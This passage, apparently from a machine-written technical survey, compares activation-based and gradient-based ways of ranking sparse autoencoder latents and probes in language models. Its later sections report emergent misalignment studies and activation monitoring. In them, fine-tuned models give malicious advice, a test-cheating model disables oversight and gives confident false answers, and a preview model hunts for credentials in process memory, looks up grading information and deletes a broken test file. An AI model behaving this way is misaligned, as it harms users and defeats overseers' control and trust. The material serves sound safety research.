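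The damage was measured in a model running on the SAE's reconstruction, so it shows only that the reconstruction depends on these latents. A test on verb agreement suggests that they have little to do with what the model represents. Delisle and Tan tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by choosing five latents from each top 50 and patching in their values from a sentence whose subject differed in number. The standard top 50 contained nothing useful for this task, and patching never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. With bypass it worked, but only 7.1, 37.5 and 2.0 per cent of the time respectively.

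Researchers with an existing SAE don't have to retrain it. They can leave out every latent whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4 per cent of the active latents, and at least 77.5 per cent of the new top 50 then have a match. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 falls from 0.097 to 0.013, so the excluded latents had looked about seven times as important as their replacements. Skipping the first token when ranking also raises the share with a match in GPT-2, from 5.5 to 70 per cent.

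SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of activations largely avoid the problem. In the example above, the two latents' activations sum to 6,000, while a single latent along PC1 would need an activation of only 3,000, so the penalty pushes training towards the single latent. For ReLU SAEs with this penalty, at least 95 per cent of the top 50 had a match in every model tested.

### Comparing units of similar size

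Zeroing median-sized activations as a control can't show whether massive activations matter because of their size or their role, since the controls are thousands of times smaller. Nothing else in the model's state is large enough for a fair comparison. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents offer more choice of units with similar sizes, which allowed Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) to hold size roughly constant in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

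One study examined single-token latents, which are sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". It subtracted each latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever the latent was active and measured the change in the logit of its word. As controls, it ablated random latents from the same SAE whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the single-token latent's. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

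If two latents have similar activations, any large difference in their effects must come from how the rest of the model uses them.

Cho and colleagues then divided the latents of Gemma 2 2B into four groups by activation magnitude. They measured the gap in damage between the two types with a rank correlation, which is 0 when neither type does more damage overall and 1 when the single-token latent does more in every pair. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.43 in the group with the smallest activations, depending on the SAE, so the gap doesn't require large activations. It was between 0.69 and 0.83 in the group with the largest activations.

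Among latents that already had this role, larger activations still went with a clearer causal effect. However, the groups mixed all the layers, and ablation did 13 to 30 times as much damage in late layers as in early ones. If activations are also larger in late layers, depth may explain part of the trend.

Controls matched on average size can still differ in other ways. Cho and colleagues tested them on the tokens where the single-token latent was active. A random latent may well be at zero on those tokens, and ablating it would then remove nothing. The controls' median effect was indeed close to zero.

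The single-token latents also had an advantage on this metric because the researchers selected them for decoder directions close to the word's embedding. A further test used controls whose alignment with that embedding was most similar to that of the single-token latents. Ablating the single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, ablating these controls lowered the word's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, so much of the effect there may come from the direction alone.

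## Whether observed activations can determine the effect of an intervention

Magnitude, frequency and correlation all describe what a network did on inputs it has already processed. Guo and colleagues prove that when such a score predicts the effects of interventions badly, a more sophisticated statistic cannot, in general, do better. Their proof covers every quantity calculated only from recorded activations and outputs. They call these quantities observational.

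### Two models with identical records

Suppose a layer has two units, and a researcher has recorded their activations and the network's output on two prompts.

| Prompt | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The rest of the network might compute either 2 × first unit or 2 × first unit + 5 × second unit. Both formulas reproduce the table, so every average, correlation and statistical test comes out the same. But raising the second unit by 1 doesn't change the output under the first formula and raises it by 5 under the second. If we replace the 5 with −5, the effect changes sign and the table stays the same.

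The general proof works the same way. Let F be the function that turns a vector of activations into the output, let x₁ be one of the recorded vectors, and let v be a direction perpendicular to all the differences between recorded vectors. For any number t, define

F_t(x) = F(x) + t × v · (x − x₁)

On the recorded inputs the extra term is zero, so F_t and F give the same outputs. If we add εv to the activations, where v has length one and ε is small, the output of F_t changes by εt more than the output of F. Since t can be any number, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The same argument applies to any edit that no combination of the recorded differences can produce, even if the edit isn't exactly perpendicular to them.

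Real edits nearly always have a part that lies outside the recorded variation in activations. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the differences between activations in a group span at most ten directions, while the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates at every token position. In all four models they studied, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the recorded variation.

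More data would help, because enough varied inputs would eventually cover every direction. That takes thousands of prompts for a single token position, and many more to estimate how the output changes around each of them. The proof also assumes that the network could have computed F_t, and perhaps training rules out most such functions. One assumption about training is that a unit responds strongly to dogs because later layers use the response. This may often be true, but the recorded activations can't establish it.

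Researchers who have the weights can distinguish F from F_t with one backward pass. The proof is therefore mainly a reason to compute gradients or run interventions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same limit using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, the next is intervention, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For example, a layer's activations may predict whether a model will refuse a request, but something in an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. Changing the layer might then do nothing. If changing it does raise the refusal rate, the intervention works on the tested prompts, but other layers may also be involved and the effect may not carry over to new prompts. Interventions rule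 out some explanations that observation can't, but they usually don't rule out every alternative.

### Two coordinates that always move together

To compare association with intervention, Guo and colleagues needed to turn an association into a predicted effect. They used a linear probe, which is a linear model fitted to predict a label or an output from activations. If the output tends to be 3 higher when a unit is 1 higher, the probe's prediction for raising the unit by 1 is an increase of 3. For a single unit, this slope is just the correlation in different units:

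slope = correlation × (standard deviation of output / standard deviation of activation)

Suppose two coordinates are equal on every input, with values (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the output equals the second coordinate. A probe fitted to the first coordinate fits the output perfectly with a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output does not depend on the first coordinate.

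The two coordinates score the same on magnitude, frequency and correlation, and more inputs won't distinguish them as long as they stay equal. The gradient does, since it is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. SAE latents can be related in a similar way when the dictionary splits one concept among several latents that tend to be active together.

### Three sources of error in a probe

The gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect, which is gradient attribution averaged over inputs, has three parts:

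probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. They calculate only the first-order effect, but the actual effect is also easy to calculate.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
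| (x, x) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the probe fits a straight line through the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The curvature term, which Guo and colleagues call the Stein residual, comes from the difference between the slope of the fitted line and the curve's average slope at those inputs, and here it is −2. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.

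The second row is the example with equal coordinates. The two coordinates always rise together in the recorded data, but the edit changes only the first, so the whole error is the omitted-variable term, which is 1. The same error occurs when a probe uses only the last token of a prompt and the intervention changes a latent at earlier tokens.

The covariance term matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies between inputs. In the third row, setting x to zero changes it by 0 on one input, where the gradient is 0, and by −2 on the other, where the gradient is 1. The probe multiplies the average edit, −1, by its slope of 0.5, which gives −0.5. The first-order effect is the average of the products 0 × 0 and −2 × 1, which is −1, so the covariance term is −0.5. The same relationship between activation and gradient makes a product of averages misleading for rarely active latents.

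In the third row, though, the probe is right. Removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one input and has no effect on the other, for an average change of −0.5. The recorded activations included zero, so the records already contained the effect of setting x to zero. The first-order prediction overestimates the drop because the gradient at x = 2 is steeper than the average slope between x = 2 and x = 0. In the first row, neither prediction is right. The formula gives the exact difference between a probe and the first-order effect, but experiments are needed to determine which is closer to the actual effect in a language model.

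### Predictions against measured effects

Guo and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word and adding two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. They measured the output as the log probability of the right answer, in standard deviations for the task.

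The researchers started with very small steering edits, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent. For each task they took the latents with the steepest probe slopes, which gave 380 latent-task pairs. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect per unit of steering, while the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. For edits this small, that match is little more than a check that the gradient code works. The probe's error is more informative. To test whether noise could explain it, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations of probes whose true slopes equalled the attributions, and none produced a gap as large as the real one.

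Next they set single latents to zero, an edit that nobody would call tiny, and compared the result with both predictions.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

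The probe got the sign right less often than chance, mostly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe used only the final token position, and it predicted no change for the many latents that were never active there. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to scores averaged over all positions, nearly all of these zero predictions disappeared. The new predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 17 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and were usually several times too large.

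In one comparison of selection rules, sets of units chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by differences in class averages in 24 of the 28.

FDFI, the strongest observational method compared with attribution, estimates how much each latent contributes to predicting the output while allowing for correlations between latents. Attribution did better in 23 of 28 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.49 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.18 to 1.44), but FDFI was ahead on average on Gemma 2 2B. These results are too uncertain to show that attribution is better than FDFI.

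The rules also built their sets differently. Attribution selected the set with the largest total predicted effect, so its latents tended to push the answer in the same direction. The other rules selected the latents with the highest scores regardless of the direction of their effects, so some of those effects may have cancelled out. This difference could explain part of attribution's lead, even over correlation.

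Attribution's advantage also shrinks as steering gets stronger. The researchers took the latents FDFI had selected for each task and checked how often attribution's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest measured effect per unit of steering.

| Steering strength | Attribution ranked the strongest latent first |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 of 28 |
| The latent's highest recorded activation | 16 of 28 |
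| Twice that activation | 10 of 28 |
| Five times that activation | 5 of 28 |

Choosing at random would be right in about 3 of the 28. At five times the highest activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 65 to 74 per cent of these latents. Arad and colleagues used ten times the highest activation for their output score. A first-order estimate is unreliable well before that point, so researchers need to run the intervention to find the effect of steering that strong.

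### The prompt about Turkey

Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for the task of naming a country's language, and Guo and colleagues set two of them to zero, one at a time. The size of each edit is the length of the vector removed, over all positions after the first. The changes are in standard deviations of the log probability.

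| FDFI rank | Size of the edit | Change predicted by the gradient | Measured change | New probability of "Turkish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.353 |
| 23 | 24.2 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.403 |

Removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the answer, although the vector removed was four times as long as the one for the 23rd-ranked latent. Removing the 23rd made the correct answer, "Turkish", more likely, so that latent had been making it less likely on this prompt. The gradient predicted both results closely.

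FDFI ranks latents by their association with the output, so the example doesn't directly test a ranking by raw magnitude. Still, of these two latents, the one that contributed more to the model's state had a much smaller effect.

Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results. Their selection rule required a task where the attribution set had beaten the FDFI set, and this was the only combination of model and task that qualified. The example illustrates how the two rankings can diverge, but not how often they do.

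On another prompt from the same task, "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradient's predictions for the two single latents were again close, but its summed predictions for groups of ten had the wrong direction. When the researchers removed the ten latents chosen by attribution together, the predicted change was a rise of 0.316, but the measured change was a fall of 0.066. For the ten chosen by FDFI, the prediction was a rise of 0.176 and the result was a fall of 0.142. These edits were five or six times as large as removing the 23rd-ranked latent alone, and a sum of separate estimates leaves out any interaction between latents.

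### Directions for detecting and directions for steering

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) offers a more optimistic theory. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a direction that measures a concept determines the direction that changes it.

Their theory applies to the model's final state, just before the unembedding. They represent a concept such as male versus female by the difference between the unembedding vectors of paired words, like "king" and "queen". The dot product of that difference with the final state measures the concept. A good steering vector raises this product without changing the corresponding product for any concept that can vary independently of the first, such as English versus French.

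Suppose there are only two coordinates, and the measuring directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding (1, 0) to the state raises the gender score by 1, but it also raises the language score by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score alone. So the right direction for measuring gender and the right direction for changing it are different, but we can calculate one from the other. For a real model, Park and colleagues use

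steering direction = C⁻¹ × measuring direction

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. They tested this on Llama 2 7B and found evidence for it across a range of concepts.

This is compatible with the proof by Guo and colleagues because the calculation uses the unembedding vectors, which are part of the model's weights and aren't contained in recorded activations and outputs. The calculation also applies at a point where only one linear step and a softmax remain, whereas a unit in the middle of the model affects the output through many nonlinear layers. The measuring direction differs from an ordinary probe, which can pick up correlated concepts. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French, which could pick up signs of male gender if French text were disproportionately about men. Nevertheless, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation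 Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work justifies using probes, SAEs and steering vectors by assuming that concepts are linear directions.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the link between probing and steering in the middle layers of three language models. A small example helps explain why the two might favor different directions. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is a concept plus noise, and its second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. But a change in the concept affects only the first coordinate, while steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second.

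They compared a range of directions given by

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average states with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance of the states within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that cancels noise, as in the example, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in averages. To keep the comparison fair, they measured every direction's steering effect at the same amount of disturbance to unrelated text.

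For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in averages than the best probe was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well and a direction between them worked best, though much of its advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

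The difference in averages is computed from recorded activations alone, and it steered fairly well in these tests. The proof by Guo and colleagues means that recorded activations cannot guarantee such a result, but they can still support a good guess about what an intervention will do.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, improved probes by adding information about the rest of the network. They measure a concept by the total probability of a set of words associated with it, and split the first-order effect of a steering edit into three factors:

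effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the edit changes the logits relative to one another, regardless of which words they belong to. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and whether each word is on the concept's list. If alignment is negative, the edit suppresses the concept. Responsiveness depends only on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.1 when q is 0.01. Even a well-chosen direction may therefore have very little effect on a prompt where the concept's words are extremely unlikely.

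Across four models and 50 concepts, directions found from differences in averages had 26 per cent more capacity than those found by probes. Shafran and Geva then trained probes using only high-capacity directions. The median steering score improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3 per cent. Finding the high-capacity directions requires the gradients of the logits, so the improvement did not come from observed activations alone.

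### A truth probe and deceptive answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the latents a probe relies on most also affect the model's behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

One ranking of the SAE's 16,384 latents used the alignment between each latent's decoder direction and the probe. A second ranking used the average absolute gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

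They then removed sets of latents and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing latents on both lists flipped from 13 per cent of answers, with 16 latents, to 27 per cent, with 54. Removing sets of the same size taken only from the probe's list flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random sets flipped about 1 per cent. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing the shared latents flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and removing those only on the probe's list flipped 8.5 per cent.

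Tiwari and colleagues also compared five sets of 16 latents. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

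The latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the shared latents did, but flipped half as many answers. This supports the title, but the best set of latents also came from the probe. The researchers chose it by training a small model to reproduce the probe's score from a few latents, counting each latent's activation as well as its alignment. They used no gradients of the output of the model under study. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, and the 16 latents in this set flipped nearly as many.

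The gradient ranking leaves out the activation and can put inactive latents near the top, so its poor result isn't evidence against gradient attribution. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so latents near the top may push the answer in opposite directions. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test gradient times activation, the obvious comparison for their best set. On this evidence, a ranking should take activation into account, even if activation alone ranks latents poorly.

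Removing the shared latents also did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent. These latents seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is the deceptive answer.

The method failed on a second probe, which detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. In Qwen3 8B, the SAE's reconstruction accounted for only 26 per cent of that probe's score, and the reconstruction error accounted for the rest. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the model's actual activations.

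## Finding the units behind misaligned behaviour

Safety researchers often try to explain behaviour that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of programming answers with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a version fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

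### Latents that rise after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ranked latents by activation difference, the gap in a latent's average activation between two models. They fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, each in a different field such as health, law or car maintenance. They ran these models and the original on 44 open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. They kept the 1,000 latents, from an SAE with 2.1 million, whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning.

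Wang and colleagues used the activations only to shorten the list of latents to 1,000. Testing all 2.1 million would take about 92 million answers, even at one answer per question. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. A grading model rated valid answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

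The table lists the ten latents with the strongest effects. The original model gave no misaligned answers without steering.

| Latent | Rank by rise on the 44 questions | Rank by rise on the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
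| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 | 9% |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 | 8% |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 | 7% |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 | 6% |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 | 6% |

The toxic persona latent, which OpenAI also calls the "misaligned persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but not in models trained on bad legal advice.

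Ranking latents by activation difference worked well here, since the four with the strongest steering effects were all in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Still, nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent and none of them made the final ten, so a researcher who took the top-ranked latent would have picked the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also steered only with latents on their shortlists, so we can't tell from the experiment how many strong ones the ranking missed.

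They also tested why fine-tuning raised this latent. Steering the original model towards it lowered the loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised the loss on almost every dataset of correct advice, so training on wrong advice directly favoured making the latent more active. In this case, at least, the argument that training strengthens a response because the rest of the network uses it seems to be right.

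Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. They already knew about the behaviour, a grading model could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misalignment was probably among the largest changes inside the model. When they measured activations on the fine-tuning data instead of on questions designed to reveal the behaviour, the four strongest latents stayed in the top 100, but two of the weaker ones dropped out of the top 1,000 (third column of the table).

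The toxic persona latent doesn't account for everything the fine-tuned models do. On a separate set of questions, the models trained on bad advice in maths, science, health and car maintenance gave factually incorrect answers 61 to 92 per cent of the time. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent produced no incorrect answers, while steering it with the sarcasm and satire latent produced them 22 per cent of the time.

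### Attribution within one model

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who both worked on the earlier study, wanted a method that selected latents by their likely effect and needed only one model. They took prompts that the misaligned model answered acceptably only some of the time, and paired an acceptable answer to each prompt with an unacceptable one. For each latent, they used gradient attribution to estimate how much its activation on the prompt had raised the log probability of each answer, then subtracted one estimate from the other.

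Suppose a latent is 2 above its average on a prompt, and increasing it by 1 would raise the log probability of the bad answer by 0.3 and lower that of the good answer by 0.1. Its attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, so its score is the difference, 0.8. Another latent is 10 above its average, but increasing it by 1 would raise the log probability of both answers by 0.3. Its attributions are both 3, so its score is zero, although its activation is five times as far above average.

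The first case study used 35 pairs of answers and a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the top 100 latents by attribution difference. They also took the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered the misaligned model against each latent and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the new answers.

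In both case studies and both steering directions, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The test is based on grades of newly written answers, while attribution uses the probabilities of old ones, so the test doesn't simply repeat the attribution calculation.

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both studies. It also made the aligned model misbehave more than any other tested latent did, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Long political arguments activate it most, but steering with it produces aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Someone who read only its top-activating examples would probably have labelled it political. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't give its rank by activation difference, so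 it isn't clear whether the older method would have found it too.

Activation difference compares two models, while attribution difference compares two answers from one model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score on the two lists from the effect of what was compared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing couldn't have solved this by replacing attribution with activation in the second comparison. This kind of transformer processes a prompt without access to the answer that follows, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, and every latent's activation difference would be zero. A closer comparison could measure activations on the answers themselves or compute attributions in both models.

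Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many behaviours at once. Some support comes from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic compared the SAE latents' steering effects with the change in their activations over post-training, the long stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. It had difficulty finding any clear correlation, though it gives no figures. It also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so a latent can become more important without becoming more active.

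### Latents that go quiet

Ranking latents by how much their activation rises puts those that fall most at the bottom. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. It steered the misaligned models towards each of these latents to see whether the misalignment went away.

The latent whose activation fell the most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, had the strongest effect. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. All the other latents that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. The assistant persona latent responds to explanatory text such as instructions and consumer advice, and is especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies.

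This latent matters because it has become less active in the misaligned model, so a search for the strongest responses would miss it. Ranking latents by the absolute size of the change would find it. But the ten most effective latents also included the ones with the 860th and 950th largest falls in activation, so the size of a fall poorly predicts a latent's effect. Attribution measured from a suitable average could also find such latents, as in the earlier example of the inactive refusal latent.

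Steering the original model against one of these latents rarely made it misaligned, whereas steering with the misaligned persona latents could either cause or suppress misalignment. OpenAI concludes that persona latents drive misalignment and assistant latents protect against it. But redundancy among the assistant latents could produce the same pattern, as it did with units c and d in the five-unit network. Suppressing several assistant latents together would help test this.

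The two groups are also hard to compare because Wang and colleagues chose the assistant latents for their ability to correct misaligned models and the persona latents for their ability to corrupt the original model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing separately whether a direction can induce a behaviour and whether it can suppress it.

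### The same search in open-weight models

A smaller replication used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. After fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice, the researchers took its average internal state just before a reply and subtracted the original model's average. They selected the 200 latents whose decoder directions were closest to this difference, then steered with them and measured the change in the model's answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. They picked ten of these latents per model by hand, including one for an evil persona in Llama and one for sarcasm in Qwen, similar to latents in GPT-4o.

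Setting the ten latents to zero in a single layer substantially reduced, but didn't eliminate, misaligned answers, and it didn't make the models less coherent. This adds to the GPT-4o evidence, which came from steering and so couldn't prove that the latents were contributing to the misalignment before steering.

In Llama, the misalignment latents also rose in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually by less. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the rise in the toxic persona latent had perfectly separated models trained on correct data from those trained on incorrect data. An alarm triggered by any rise in such a latent might therefore work in GPT-4o but give false warnings in Llama.

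The choice of SAE also matters, because a ranking can only find latents that the SAE contains. In the replication, SAEs trained only on general text yielded far fewer latents related to misalignment than SAEs whose training data included chat. The SAE for GPT-4o was trained only on general text and still worked, perhaps because it had 16 times as many latents.

### Detecting a state

To detect misalignment, a latent has to respond reliably when the model is misaligned and stay inactive otherwise, but it doesn't have to cause the misalignment. For example, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that predicts misalignment from how far 256 SAE latents drift during fine-tuning, without intervening on them.

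The toxic persona latent was a good early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed incorrect answers into otherwise correct training data, the latent's activation rose substantially at 5 per cent incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent incorrect data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

The toxic persona latent also became more active in a GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored zero on the main misalignment questions but behaved worse on other tests. It disabled or weakened oversight in 45.7 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 22.9 per cent for a version trained on honest solutions. When questions required tools it didn't have, it gave confident answers 17.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for the honest version. Steering towards the latent increased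 oversight sabotage but not the confident false answers. The latent's activation was therefore useful for flagging a model with both problems, but its steering effect could account for only one. A different latent, active on conversations in which someone lies, was the second most effective at increasing the confident false answers.

The latent didn't detect every misaligned answer. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data became slightly incoherent and gave answers that the grader judged misaligned, even though the toxic persona latent was not very active in those models. Wang and colleagues think these answers have a different cause. If so, a detector built around one cause of bad behaviour can't be relied on to catch the others.

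False alarms are a practical problem when monitoring large numbers of transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a transcript when a latent's maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Each latent therefore flags about 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts. If there were 50 independent latents, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. Many flags had mundane explanations, such as the model reading about a concept or writing fiction that involved it. Anthropic used Claude to group the transcripts and discard these cases before people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one of the remaining transcripts, the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored while a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active.

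Here a missed detection can do more harm than a false alarm, which mostly takes time to review, because nobody looks at the transcript. In another case the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. Anthropic had trained an earlier version of the model to describe internal activations in words, and these descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of grading. It suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one, but warns that the verbal descriptions can also contain made-up details.

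### Explaining an output

Explaining a particular answer or action requires evidence about that output. A latent can be active because the model represents an action as risky, and this representation may make the action more likely, make it less likely or have no effect on it.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a programming task, so it searched for them in the memory of a running process. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory directly. Anthropic then reran the end of the session many times while steering with this latent.

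Lowering the latent reduced the search for credentials because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Moderately raising it also reduced the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. A researcher who only lowered the latent would conclude that it promotes the search, and one who only raised it would conclude that it suppresses the search. If the search rate peaks near the latent's normal activation, the gradient there is close to zero, as it is for a saturated unit, and gradient attribution would wrongly rank the latent as unimportant.

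In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a latent made the bad action more common, but stronger steering made it less common again. Anthropic attributes this to the latents representing both the forbidden action and disapproval of it, with the disapproval having the stronger effect at high activations. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" latent were all negative, which fits this account, but the similarities were low, at about 0.13 for the top three.

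Latents for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were active in the same session. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to complete the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. This is plausible, but activations alone can't confirm it. Steering against the persistence latents in that session, or ablating them, would test it directly. For the deleted test file, Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether awareness of the grader affected what the model did.

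If researchers blame misaligned behaviour on a latent that is active but doesn't cause it, they may retrain the model to fix the wrong thing. If they miss a weakly active latent that does cause the behaviour, the behaviour may return when the same conditions recur. The second mistake is harder to catch because researchers usually test only the units near the top of a ranking.

### Changing behaviour

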